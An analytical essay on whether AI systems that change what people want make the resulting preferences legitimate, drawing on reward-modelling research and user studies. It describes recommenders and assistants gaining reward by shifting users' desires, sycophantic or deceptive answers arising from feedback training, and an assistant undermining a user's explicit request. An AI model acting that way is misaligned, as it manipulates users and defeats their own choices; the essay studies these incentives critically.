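# AI systems that shape desires, and whether dispositional theories of value make the resulting preferences legitimate

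## The argument and the ideas it uses

Dispositional theories of value hold that something is valuable if and only if we would be disposed, under suitable conditions, to value it. The worth of playing the cello, for example, ultimately depends on how people would respond to it. Parents, friends, teachers and advertisers have always influenced such responses, and AI systems now do too. A feed that selects videos, or an assistant that someone talks to every day, can change what a person wants as well as provide it. The companies that run these systems often score them on how satisfied people seem to be. This raises the worry that a system could score well by making people want whatever it can easily supply, and that a dispositional theory would have to count what they got as valuable, since they would by then be disposed to value it.

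The argument behind the second worry has five steps. It uses the words "desire", "preference" and "value", which engineers and philosophers understand differently, so this section starts with the information available to AI systems.

### How AI systems learn what people want

AI systems don't observe desires, so developers choose something they can record, usually clicks or other behaviour, ratings, or comparisons between two options. They treat it as a sign of what people want and train the system to bring about more of it.

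Recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or products that each user sees, learn mostly from behaviour. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how platforms moved away from counting clicks and came to rely on dwell time (how long someone lingers), completion, shares and comments. According to one account, they did so because clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the model that ranks posts on the social network X estimates the probability of 15 kinds of response to each post, including likes, replies, clicks, pauses to read and blocks.

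Chat assistants also learn from comparisons and ratings. In a comparison, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, then gives each answer a score r. A common method sets these scores so that the probability of an annotator choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), and training pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores. The formula uses one score per answer and doesn't include when the annotator made the judgement or what had shaped their taste beforehand.

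In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta combined a model trained on such comparisons with one trained on ratings from ordinary users, who can attach a heart emoji to a chatbot's answer. About one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. In a live test, the version that put most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Too much of this training produced a model that kept signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues say that the heart is a practical proxy and that they do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days. The update had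 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, and OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

Different signs of what a person wants can also conflict. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had stated with the categories they clicked. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. Shuffling the stated interests among readers lowered this only to 62%, so a reader's own statements gave some information about their clicks, but not much. The overlap between the stated categories and the most-clicked ones (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.23.

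When people's clicks conflict with what they say they want, we can't assume that the clicks show their real preferences and the statements are insincere. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than reflective judgements, so systems trained to predict behaviour tend to favour them. Lerman wants researchers to distinguish between behaviour, preference and value.

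### What a system could aim at

If the signs diverge, a developer has to decide what they are meant to be signs of. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow, and finds trouble with each:

1. Instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do. King Midas got exactly what he asked for.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means. Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and a fast system will meet situations for which nobody has formed any.
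3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows them to prefer. People choose things that harm them, want to control how others live, and scale down their hopes when they have few opportunities. Many different sets of goals also fit the same behaviour.
4. Informed preferences or desires: it does what the person would want if rational and informed. Somebody then has to correct the preferences they observe, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm.
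5. Interest or well-being: it does what is best for the person, objectively speaking. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and that does not entitle them to steal.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. This leaves open which values to use and who picks them.

Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He adds that in practice any system would follow people's beliefs about value rather than value itself.

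The choice of target matters more once a system can influence the person as well as the world. An assistant that follows revealed preferences can raise its score by bringing the world closer to what the person prefers, or by shifting those preferences toward what it can supply.

Much of the research literature leaves the choice unstated. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 highly cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither define nor describe "values" and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values. They also found that 53% treat values as static, including some whose authors accept that values change.

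These figures are not equally reliable. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and then collected work that cited them, so they were always likely to find a high count for preferences. Their collection also stops in 2024. Pairs of readers who coded the papers gave the same answer 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, and 75% of the time on whether it defines value, but only 51% of the time on whether it treats values as static, which is little better than chance. (The paper puts overall agreement at around 85%, yet the fifteen questions in its table average about 70%.) The finding that preferences commonly stand in for values in this part of the literature looks reliable, but the figure for static values, which would matter most to a discussion of changing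 desires, is much weaker. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 papers, reports the compatible finding that researchers use "value alignment" loosely, often to mean matching a system's behaviour to what humans desire.

### Terms, and the case of Ana

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. Desires vary in strength, and a person can have one without approving of it. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and wish that she did not. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and AI systems usually model desires as preferences. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A person can have a disposition even if those conditions never arise, so someone who has never heard a cello may still be disposed to love it.

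An induced preference is one that a person has because a system acted on them, and would otherwise have lacked. Such a preference is not necessarily bad. For example, a tutoring program induces a preference when it gives a child a taste for algebra. An induced preference also doesn't always involve a new disposition. If an assistant tells someone that a restaurant has closed, she will rank her options for dinner differently, but her tastes in food will stay the same. The five-step argument requires a change in the person's dispositions.

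In a hypothetical case, Ana wants to learn the cello, and her AI assistant can spend the next twelve months in one of two ways. It can help her learn, which gives her 6 units of satisfaction a month. Or it can feed her short music clips. For the first two months the clips give her only 2 units a month, but they change what she wants. From the third month she wants only clips, and they give her 9 units a month.

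| What the assistant does | Satisfaction per month, months 1–2 | Satisfaction per month, months 3–12 | Monthly worth by her original desire | Monthly worth by the induced desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her learn the cello | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Feeds her music clips | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

The satisfaction columns use whichever desire Ana has at the time. The last two columns hold one desire fixed and apply it to every month. Putting both desires on a single scale is a large assumption, because it is not obvious that a 9 when Ana wants clips amounts to more than a 6 when she wants the cello.

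Ana's case has the same structure as a formal example that Carroll, Foote and colleagues give in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In that example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants conspiracy content. They call such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every set of desires the person could come to have. In Ana's case, the best policy is always to help with the cello if judged by her original desire, but always to play clips if judged by the induced one.

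Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics may not show which desires to judge by. The same mathematical structure can describe influence that people would welcome. Suppose Ana had at first wanted only clips, and the assistant had spent two unrewarding months getting her interested in the cello. Far fewer people would object to that influence.

### The argument in five steps

The argument runs as follows.

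1. What is valuable is what people are disposed to desire.
2. An AI system can change what people are disposed to desire.
3. So an AI system can change what is valuable.
4. So a system that instils a desire and then satisfies it has delivered something of value.
5. So instilling the desire was legitimate.

On this argument, clips are valuable once Ana is disposed to want them. The assistant has given her clips for the ten months since it changed her desires, so it did nothing wrong in changing them. "Legitimate" here means that the assistant, or the company behind it, was entitled to change her in that way. It would not be enough that Ana didn't complain. Step 1 is a rough version of a dispositional theory because it leaves out the suitable conditions, and much depends on what those conditions are.

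People with opposite aims could use this argument. Someone who runs a video feed could use it to argue that the feed does no harm, because users love what they now get. A critic of dispositional theories could argue that the conclusion is absurd and that systems plainly can change dispositions, so the claim that value depends on what we are disposed to desire must be false. Both assume that anyone who accepts 1 and 2 must accept 5. That assumption deserves at least as much suspicion as the two premises.

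If the argument did work, choosing a better target from Gabriel's list would give little protection. Ana's instructions, intentions and revealed preferences all change with the induced desire, since in month three she asks for clips, means it, and clicks on them. A system aimed at values would not be immune either if step 1 is true and value follows the dispositions that people have at the time, because her values would have changed too.

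### Three questions in one

The steps move between three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the object is valuable, which here means whether the clips are worth wanting. The second is whether the person is better off, which means whether Ana's life goes better with the clips than it would have gone with the cello. The third is whether it is permissible for an assistant to change what she wants in order to get that result. Steps 1 to 3 are about the object. Step 4 is about something that a person receives, and it is easy to read as a claim that she has benefited. Step 5 is about permission, a word that does not appear in the earlier steps.

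A thing can have value without making anyone better off. Gabriel mentions the intrinsic value of the environment as something that an approach based on interests might overlook. If there is such value, a remote forest could have it even if no person gains from the forest. Getting what one wants may also fail to make one better off. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a dispute over this. One tradition in economics treats the satisfaction of preferences as a suitable proxy for welfare, and its critics reply that preferences can rest on misinformation or on adaptation to constrained circumstances. Nor does the fact that an act benefits someone settle whether it is permissible. A surgeon who repairs a patient's knee without asking her may have helped her and still wronged her.

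Another example in Carroll and colleagues shows why it matters to keep the questions apart. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. Carroll and colleagues ask which of her preferences should have authority. One could hold that the food is worth having because she enjoys it, that she is still worse off because of her health, and that the assistant should not have worked against her explicit request, whatever happened to her health.

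The same mixture of answers is possible in Ana's case. Someone could grant that the clips have become valuable, and even that she is no worse off for the change, but deny that the assistant was entitled to make it. If Ana had asked the assistant to help her give up an ambition that was making her miserable, someone could think it did nothing wrong while still considering the clips worthless.

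## Why optimising for satisfaction rewards changing desires

A system that maximises someone's satisfaction over time can gain by changing what she wants, provided that the new desire is easier to satisfy and that changing her doesn't sacrifice too much satisfaction. Ana's assistant is in this position. Over twelve months, helping her with the cello produces 72 units of satisfaction, while feeding her clips produces 94. The assistant's developers can create this incentive simply by rewarding total satisfaction, even if they never thought about changing anyone's desires.

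Stuart Russell warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that optimising for satisfaction can reward a system for changing people's desires, and Carroll and colleagues later built a mathematical model of when this happens.

### A model with changeable desires

Researchers often use a Markov decision process, or MDP, to describe a system that acts over time. An MDP has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, H, called the horizon. Because the reward function never changes, an ordinary MDP that uses it to represent a person's desires assumes that those desires stay the same.

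The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues drops that assumption. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can come to have. Each cognitive state θ determines how she evaluates what happens.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
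- R(θ; s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

A single action can thus change both the world and the person, and the same step can score differently depending on the person's cognitive state. In Ana's case, s is the number of months of clips she has had, and θ is either "wants the cello" or "wants clips". The second month of clips changes θ from the first to the second. R contains the monthly scores for the cello and for clips under each desire.

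In Ana's case, θ stands only for a desire. In general it covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards from people can't separate these from preferences. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast will give a second breakfast a low score. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in her reward function, but a learning method might record it as one. So a system that provably gains by changing θ may be gaining by changing something other than desires.

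Ana's desire can be part of the state in an MDP, with one reward function that takes it into account, but somebody still has to decide which desire to use when scoring each month. The obvious choice is the desire she has that month, and this choice creates the incentive to change her desire.

### Scoring each step by the desire of the moment

Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. It adds up the scores that the person gives at each step, using the cognitive state she has at that step:

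U_RT = Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, then adding up the scores, has some intuitive appeal, since the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Some recommender systems maximise something close to this total. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most total reward. Developers who train a recommender this way usually set the reward at each step equal to engagement, such as a click. A user clicks on what appeals to her at that moment, so the sum of her clicks is a sum of scores from her successive cognitive states.

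The match is only approximate. It requires that a user's history reveal her cognitive state well enough, that users in the same cognitive state change in the same ways, and that the training data cover enough kinds of user. If these conditions fail, the system maximises some blend of what different people wanted at different times. Carroll and colleagues expect that this blend would almost certainly still reward some kind of influence, though it would be much harder to say which kind.

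Their example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows the incentive at its starkest. Bob gives these scores:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Showing Bob the content makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The first showing therefore scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, showing him the content every time gives a total of 100H − 200, while leaving him alone gives 10H. Influencing him therefore scores lower over one or two steps and higher over any longer horizon. The running totals for Bob and Ana are as follows:

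| Steps (months for Ana) | Bob, left alone | Bob, influenced | Ana, cello | Ana, clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 18 | 13 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | 24 | 22 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | 30 | 31 |
| 12 | 120 | 1,000 | 72 | 94 |

Ana's total satisfaction from watching clips overtakes her total from playing the cello in the fifth month. An assistant that maximised her satisfaction over a four-month trial would therefore help her practise, but over a five-month trial it would play her clips.

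Someone might object that Bob's scores must be wrong. If he really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first −100 should become more negative the longer he would spend as one, until influencing him no longer raises the total score. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could also inflate his scores to make sure the influence goes ahead, the original Bob could respond, and so on without end.

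Optimising real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another of their examples, the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both prefer that the system do nothing. Influence is still the best policy at every step except the last, because the changed person scores on a more generous scale, and even their lower score of 20 is well above anything the original person gives.

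This is another reason to doubt that the scores of different selves belong on a single scale. The incentive to change desires remains even if they don't, because a developer who adds up clicks counts a click from the earlier Ana the same as a click from the later Ana.

### Influence incentives and Theorem 1

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with inaction, in which the system does nothing at every step. People change anyway, so the model assigns a probability to each course that the person's cognitive states could take under inaction. A policy influences her if it makes those probabilities different. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it does so:

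P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | inaction), for every optimal policy π*.

Because of the word "every", the objective creates no influence incentive if even one of the best policies leaves the person as she would otherwise have been.

In another respect the definition is broad, because it includes side effects. Suppose developers reward a system only for acting randomly, and random actions happen to change people. The definition counts this as an influence incentive, even though the change itself earns no reward. Carroll and colleagues chose the broad version because accidental influence can be harmful too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a more realistic case, in which a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment shows more and more short, fast, highly stimulating content. That content could shift people's desires even if the shift didn't improve the recommender's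 score.

The definition also doesn't separate good influence from bad. A program that is rewarded when children come to enjoy algebra has an influence incentive. Inaction is hard to define for a feed, which has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

With this definition they prove a general result, Theorem 1, about a simple kind of DR-MDP. The person starts in cognitive state θ_A and can move to only one other, θ_B. She moves only if the system takes a particular influencing action, she can't move back, and nothing happens by chance. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an endless future, when the system follows policy π starting from s and θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s_B the state right after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy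 π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change her. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the system can keep the changed person more satisfied on average than it could ever keep the original one, then over a long enough period the best policy is to change her.

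The proof works because changing her takes a limited number of steps, so the loss it causes is also limited. The advantage afterwards stays above ε per step, so over a long enough horizon the total advantage exceeds the loss. For Ana, the long-run averages are 9 with clips and 6 with the cello, a difference of 3 a month, and the horizon is long enough from month five. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the sums above give the same result.

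The theorem is compatible with many systems that lack this incentive. If clips gave the changed Ana only 5 units a month, they would yield less total reward than the cello over any horizon. The theorem also counts distant rewards at full value, whereas developers often discount them, multiplying each reward by some factor below 1 for every step of delay. With an endless horizon and a monthly discount factor γ, clips beat the cello for Ana only if 2 + 7γ² > 6, which requires γ to be above about 0.76. An assistant that discounted more steeply would help with the cello however long the arrangement lasted.

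### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues found that earlier researchers disagreed about whether shortening a system's horizon reduces its incentive to influence people. Some recommended short horizons because long ones can reward influence, while others gave examples in which a one-step horizon created an influence incentive or a longer horizon removed one. Both groups can be right, because the length of the horizon matters in three ways.

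A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's taste takes ten steps, a system trained on only five steps at a time can't complete the change or learn that it works. A longer horizon can also give the gains from influence time to make up for earlier losses, as they do for Ana in month five. But it can also take in losses that arrive late, which makes influence less rewarding.

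Carroll and colleagues illustrate the late costs with clickbait. A site can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at once, but it leaves her disillusioned with the site's recommendations, and her later engagement falls. A system that considers only the next step shows clickbait to any user who still trusts the site. One that plans further ahead shows her news. (If the period has a fixed end, the best policy switches to clickbait at the very last step, when no later engagement remains to lose.)

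So a short horizon doesn't solve the problem. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They warn, as a hypothetical, that lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might let a recommender learn to encourage addictive use, which takes more steps to bring about. Unlike Ana, the clickbait user has lost trust in the site. That is closer to a change of belief than to a new taste, so a theorist of value could accept the example without supposing that anything had become more or less valuable.

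Influence can also be the best policy only at intermediate horizons. In one of their constructed cases, influence scores −10 in each of the first two steps and 9 in the third, then one point less in each later step, while leaving the person alone always scores 1. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would conclude that the system had no incentive to influence anyone.

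It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. As of 2024, most deployed recommenders were myopic, meaning they chose each item for its immediate predicted result. Some, however, predicted a long-term result, such as how long the user would go on watching in that session. Suppose a company deploys such a recommender, records how long people watch after each recommendation, retrains the predictor on those records, and repeats. In each round, the predictor learns how long people watch after a recommendation, given what the system goes on to recommend, and the system then picks the items with the best new predictions. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning procedure. With accurate enough predictions, it reaches the policy that is best over the whole session. In practice, predictions are imperfect, audiences change, and companies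 filter and re-rank the results, so nobody knows how close real systems come. Still, a company can't rule out long-term influence just because its system picks one item at a time.

### Ratings that people give afterwards

An annotator who compares two answers from a chat assistant has read them both by the time she picks one. Carroll and colleagues think that training on such judgements most resembles an objective in which the last cognitive state scores every step:

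U_final = Σ R(θ_H; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The resemblance is clearest if each step is one token, a word or part of a word. The annotator begins with some view of what a good answer would be, her view may shift as she reads, and she judges the whole answer by the view she ends up with. An answer can win her approval either by meeting her initial view or by changing it, for instance through flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophantic and deceptive answers from language models may partly come from this.

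Final reward leaves more room for influence than real-time reward does, because it leaves the person's earlier objections out of the sum. With Bob, influence scores higher after one step, since the conspiracy theorist he has become values having been shown the content at 100 and being left alone at 10. Ana's two dull months of clips gave her 2 units each at the time, but they count as 9 each once she wants clips. Under final reward, clips therefore already score 18 against 12 after two months, and 108 against 72 over the year.

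The comparison with chat assistants is loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on annotators returning to the same starting point before each answer, and on a broad idea of preference change that includes someone coming to like a paragraph as she reads it. If a whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks more like a myopic objective, since it rewards only the next answer.

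Another gap is that the annotator and the eventual user are usually different people. Training of this kind directly rewards influence on the annotator. Habits that influence her may also influence users, but that needs separate evidence. The gap closes when the ratings come from users, as with the hearts Meta collected and the thumbs ratings OpenAI added to its reward signals. If a company collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every answer and trained an assistant to maximise the total over a long conversation, the objective would be close to real-time reward. A single rating at the end, applied to the whole conversation, would be close to final reward. As far as Carroll and colleagues knew in 2024, the first arrangement was not common practice.

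### Whether a system would find the policy

All of these results concern the best policy for a given objective, which may differ from the policy a real system learns in training. Early discussions did not always distinguish the two. Russell, for example, wrote that algorithms designed to maximise clicks on social media learn to make users more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. He presented this as already happening, with grave political consequences.

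Predictability also differs from satisfaction. A user who ignores every post is easy to predict but gives a feed no clicks. A system gains from predictable users if its developers score it on the accuracy of its predictions, and from satisfied users if they score it on engagement.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a recommender that developers score on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The second method includes driving away unpredictable users, which doesn't alter anyone's desires. Krueger and colleagues also noted that the problem could arise wherever developers train on human feedback, since a system can get better feedback by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

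Its most useful contribution here is to define three terms. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the system would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. The system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Theorem 1 concerns only whether an incentive is present.

Krueger and colleagues then tested what turns an existing incentive into a revealed one, which the learner acts on. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward on the next turn by one point. The learner was meant to maximise only the current turn's reward, so if training worked as intended it would always defect. Simple learners did so almost every time. The researchers then added an outer training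 loop, which ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, even though the scoring rule had not changed. A common method called Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without the outer loop.

A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news recommender. Adding the outer loop improved accuracy but made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, the outer loop was associated with less drift than ordinary training. Rotating learners among copies of the simulation, so that none could benefit from changes it had made to its own users, worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

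These experiments are good evidence that changing the training method can bring out an incentive that was already there, and the accuracy threshold gives some reason to expect more of this from stronger systems. They are no evidence about how easily real people change, because the researchers built the simulated users to always become more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top. The recommender was also a very small network.

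Later work has mostly restated the incentive in more general terms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), for example, says that recommenders gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and counts rewards for going against users' true preferences as an alignment failure. Carroll and colleagues considered it an open question in 2024 whether deployed systems have found such strategies, and answering it requires measurements on real systems and people.

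There is some reason to expect that many systems won't find these strategies. To discover that clips eventually raise its score, Ana's assistant would have to use them for two months while scoring worse than it otherwise would, then connect the later gain with what it did at the start. It could raise its score more simply by learning which pieces she likes to practise. Such improvements are probably easier to find early in training, although they eventually run out.

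The argument also assumes that desires are easy to change, and in Ana's case we can calculate how easy they need to be. Her assistant loses 4 units for every month it spends changing her and gains 3 for every month afterwards. Over a year, changing her gives a higher total if it takes five months or less. At five months, clips total 73 and the cello 72, while at six months clips total only 66. So if Ana takes six months to change, an assistant optimising over one year would leave her desires alone, but one optimising over two years would change them.

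Influence can also fail. Suppose that two months of clips change her with probability p, and that if they don't, the assistant detects this and spends the other ten months on the cello. A failed attempt then scores 64, compared with 72 for not trying. Trying has the higher expected score if 94p + 64(1 − p) > 72, which holds when p is above about 27%. If the assistant doesn't detect the failure and keeps playing clips all year, a failed attempt scores only 24, and p has to exceed about 69%.

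Most people's long-standing ambitions may well be too firm to change easily. But a system that serves millions of people and adapts to each one can still raise total satisfaction by influencing only the users whose desires are easy enough to change, and satisfying the existing desires of the rest.

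## What has been measured in recommenders and assistants

To find out whether Ana's assistant had changed what she is disposed to want, researchers would have to measure her desire for the cello and for clips before and after she started using the assistant. They would also need a comparison group of similar people who didn't get the clips, because ambitions fade for many reasons. Most studies of AI users lack these measurements and comparisons. If researchers randomly assigned large groups of people to get the clips or not, they could estimate the average effect even without the first measurement, but they couldn't tell which individuals had changed.

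Next, they would need a period without the assistant. If Ana deletes the app and is back at her cello within a week, the assistant probably changed a habit or a mood and left her standing tendencies alone. They should also ask whether she endorses the change, since a measure of wanting alone can't distinguish a new passion from an unwelcome craving. (The person answering would be the one whom the assistant had changed, which limits what her answer can settle.)

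They would still have to rule out a change of belief. If the clips convinced Ana that she has no ear for pitch, she might give up the cello without any change in her tastes.

No study described here meets all of these conditions. Many measure behaviour or opinions instead of desires, and most of those that ask what people want stop collecting data when participants stop using the system.

### Behaviour

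Recommenders produce a lot of data on behaviour, but a change in what people click is weak evidence of a change in what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking algorithm showed people more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

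This result is weak evidence against the idea that the feed had taught people to want what it supplied, since they might then have said they liked it. But Milli and colleagues compared two sets of posts and did not track anyone's desires over time. Users might have disliked the feed's posts even more if they had never been on Twitter.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States from using more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in the treatment group and one day in the comparison group. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 standard deviations. Time spent working did not differ significantly between the groups.

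When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or company the participants would otherwise have sought from an AI. These participants had evidently kept the disposition to ask friends and colleagues for help but had been acting on it less often. So an assistant can change what people do every day while leaving at least some of their dispositions in place.

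Two weeks after the block ended, the treatment group reported spending less time with AI than the comparison group, by 0.43 standard deviations. Usage data shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference, but that estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible both with no drop and with a drop as large as people reported. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who wanted it most.

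The longest follow-up after access ended comes from healthcare. In the experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients could use a chatbot until their doctor's visit ended, when the link expired. Three to six months later, they were visiting doctors no more or less often than patients without access, but the chatbot's effect on their diagnostic testing persisted. The paper leaves two explanations open. Patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, or one exposure may have lastingly changed what they ask doctors for. They may also have remembered what the chatbot told them about tests, which would be a change of belief.

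### Opinions and value judgements

Flattering advice can change how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of them in detail. In one, 800 people each talked with an AI model for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed users' actions either about as often as commercial models do or less often.

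People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the less flattering one. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. In the other experiment, 804 people read a short invented dispute and a single AI response, and the differences were larger, about 2 points for being in the right and 1.5 points for willingness to repair. These are sizeable effects for such brief contact. However, Cheng and colleagues asked their questions straight after the conversation or the reading. Both groups also got advice from an AI, so some of the difference could come from the less flattering model talking people out of their original view.

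It's also doubtful that anyone's desires changed. Someone who apologises whenever she thinks she is in the wrong will be less willing to apologise once a chatbot has persuaded her that she was right. The chatbot has changed her belief about one quarrel and left her disposition as it was.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for changed value judgements in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when the paper came out. The paper uses the term "value judgement distortion potential" for conversations in which users hand moral judgements over to the AI, so the AI's values could replace their own. Severe cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Typically, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was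 manipulating them, and they accepted the assistant's confident verdict.

Sharma and colleagues then searched for conversations in which a user had actually made a judgement at odds with their own values, and found none in this sample. They found users who had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and users who had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

We can conclude little from the zero, because the researchers counted a case only if the user recognised the problem within the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. They would have missed anyone who had come to hold new values and was happy with them, which is the kind of user who matters for a dispositional theory. Another Claude model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

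### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but someone can keep craving a drug that they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether wanting and liking also diverge when people use assistants that behave like friends.

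Researchers made five versions of the same model, from very cold and formal to very warm, using a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's internal representations that can be added or subtracted to change its behaviour. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions and asked them to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their emotional lives or about government policy.

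After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions as 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, this lead had fallen to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. Signs of wanting did not follow the same course:

- Sadness that the week's conversations were over was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, averaged over the month. It rose in every group, and faster with warmer models.
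- At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for what they had said at the start.
- Talking about emotional topics, as opposed to policy, raised that intention by 7.5 points.

Using the warm versions for a month had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with using the cold ones. Moderately warm models had the largest effects on attachment and intentions, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than the models with the largest effects.

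This is the best evidence so far that an assistant's manner can change what people want, but it has several limits. Sadness at a conversation ending is only a proxy for wanting more of it, and much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. A more direct question, about wishing to talk to the AI between sessions, was part of a reliance measure that differed by less than 3 points. The main comparison was between warm and cold versions, so some of the difference in intentions may have come from cold models putting people off AI companionship.

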